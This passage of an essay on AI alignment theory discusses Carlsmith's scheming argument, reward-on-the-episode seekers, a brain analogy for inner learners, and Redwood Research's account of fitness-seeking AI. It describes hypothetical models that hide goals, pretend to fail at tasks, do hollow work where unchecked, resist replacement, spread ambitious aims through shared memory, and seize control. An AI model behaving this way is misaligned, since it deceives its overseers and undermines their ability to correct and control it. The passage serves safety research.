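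Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a more capable model could acquire a long-term goal. The goal might develop by itself, before it plays any part in gaming the training. For example, "get as many coins as possible, ever" and "get as many coins as possible in ten minutes" can earn the same reward if training stops counting after ten minutes. Or training might turn the model into a schemer because scheming raises its score. Carlsmith put the chance of substantial scheming at about 25% if developers used the standard methods of 2023 to train a goal-directed model that understood its situation and was somewhat more capable than humans.

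A model that wants only reward on the episode is easier to deal with in three respects:

- **It reveals what it wants.** Developers can offer it reward for behaving badly, and it will take the offer. A schemer may refuse because it expects to gain more by waiting.
- **It has a deadline.** If seizing power would take at least six months and the episode is shorter, the model has no reason to help. It would even report another AI's plot if reporting paid.
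- **It shows its abilities.** Asked to hack a computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen, it will try its best, since developers can check the result and reward it. A schemer might pretend to fail.

It is difficult to tell whether a real model is seeking reward on the episode or scheming, because a schemer that was playing along would have reason to write much the same things as a reward seeker. In March 2026 OpenAI published reasoning in which a model trying to pass a test wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation". A model seeking reward on the episode would reason this way. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critical forum post, re-examines the published transcripts and questions whether they show what the researchers say. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that many people reacted to o3's reasoning from late in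 training by calling the model just a reward-on-the-episode seeker, and therefore less alarming. It responds that "we can't tell what it is".

### What the brain suggests

Scholl's post about Botvinick also includes an observation that counts against its main argument. If the prefrontal theory is right, dopamine has trained an inner learner in every human brain, yet catastrophic misalignment between the two seems rare. Inner learners might therefore be fairly safe by default.

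One reply is that we wouldn't necessarily notice such misalignment in people. Someone who goes on hunger strike acts against what their reward system would reinforce. We usually call this willpower, because we favor the inner learner's goal over the reward signal. An AI's developers would have the opposite preference.

The comparison also makes frozen networks seem easier to correct than they are, because dopamine keeps adjusting the brain throughout life. If a person's habits stop being rewarding, this slow process can correct them. After training ends, only the reward in its context can correct an in-context learner, and only if the learner responds to that reward.

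Some people care about what happens trillions of years from now, although evolution has been running for only a few billion. Carlsmith cites them to show that a process can produce goals that reach much further into the future than anything it could select for. This is the best support that human evolution gives to the premise about aims beyond the episode.

Human evolution still isn't a case of scheming, because few people have as many children as they can in order to gain power later. For a closer parallel, Carlsmith imagines aliens who want humans to value having children above all else and who check only the birth rate. If the aliens found out that humans wanted something else, they would destroy the Earth 300 years later. People who kept the birth rate up for the sake of their other aims would be doing what a schemer does in training. They would need to know about the aliens and care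 about the distant future, and natural selection alone guarantees neither.

### How dangerous is a pure reward-seeker?

An optimist can accept that training produces inner learners and even that these learners have goals. In the agents built so far, the most likely goal is reward before the episode ends, after which the agents forget everything. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) adds that models of this general kind are often easy to satisfy and don't share a goal with their other copies. One copy would report another if rewarded for it, which makes such models useful as monitors. Developers would also probably notice the problem early, because a model whose goal concerns only the present has little reason to hide it. AdA, whose inner learning lasts for minutes, couldn't do much harm whatever its goal.

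The case for worry doesn't need an inner learner as weak as AdA's to become powerful by itself. A language model already has most of its abilities in its weights, so what it learns in context only has to redirect them. Nor does it need a secret long-term goal. Redwood Research describes four ways in which a model that wants only to score well could still lead to disaster:

- **Hollow work.** It does well only where someone might check. Safety research is hard to check, so developers could end up trusting plans that merely look good.
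- **Unstable motives.** One copy picks up an ambitious aim while working, perhaps from an especially ambitious task, and passes it to others through shared notes or memory.
- **Manipulation.** Another AI, or a person seeking power, offers it what it wants.
- **Taking control.** Once a model is capable enough, seizing control may be the surest way to secure even a modest reward.

In-context learners seem particularly prone to unstable motives and vulnerable to manipulation. If an agent has learned to do whatever its recent rewards favour, anyone who can write those rewards can steer it. Clearing its context at the end of an episode prevents this only if the agent can't pass information to later instances.

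The risk of takeover depends heavily on how long the model thinks its episode is. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. A model that gets its reward after building one training environment has little time to disempower anyone, but a model that treats its whole deployment as one episode has much more. Carlsmith adds that a model might care whether the stored record of its reward is ever edited, which would give it a reason to hold on to power indefinitely.

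Noticing the problem may not solve it either. If developers train a model against the tests that exposed it, the model may learn to distrust the tests, or training may replace it with one whose main goal is to remain in use. Such a model would give up reward now to avoid being replaced, a behaviour nobody has found in the in-context learners. Redwood Research expects competition to make this mistake tempting, because a company that finds a misaligned model must deploy it anyway, train away the warning signs or fall behind.
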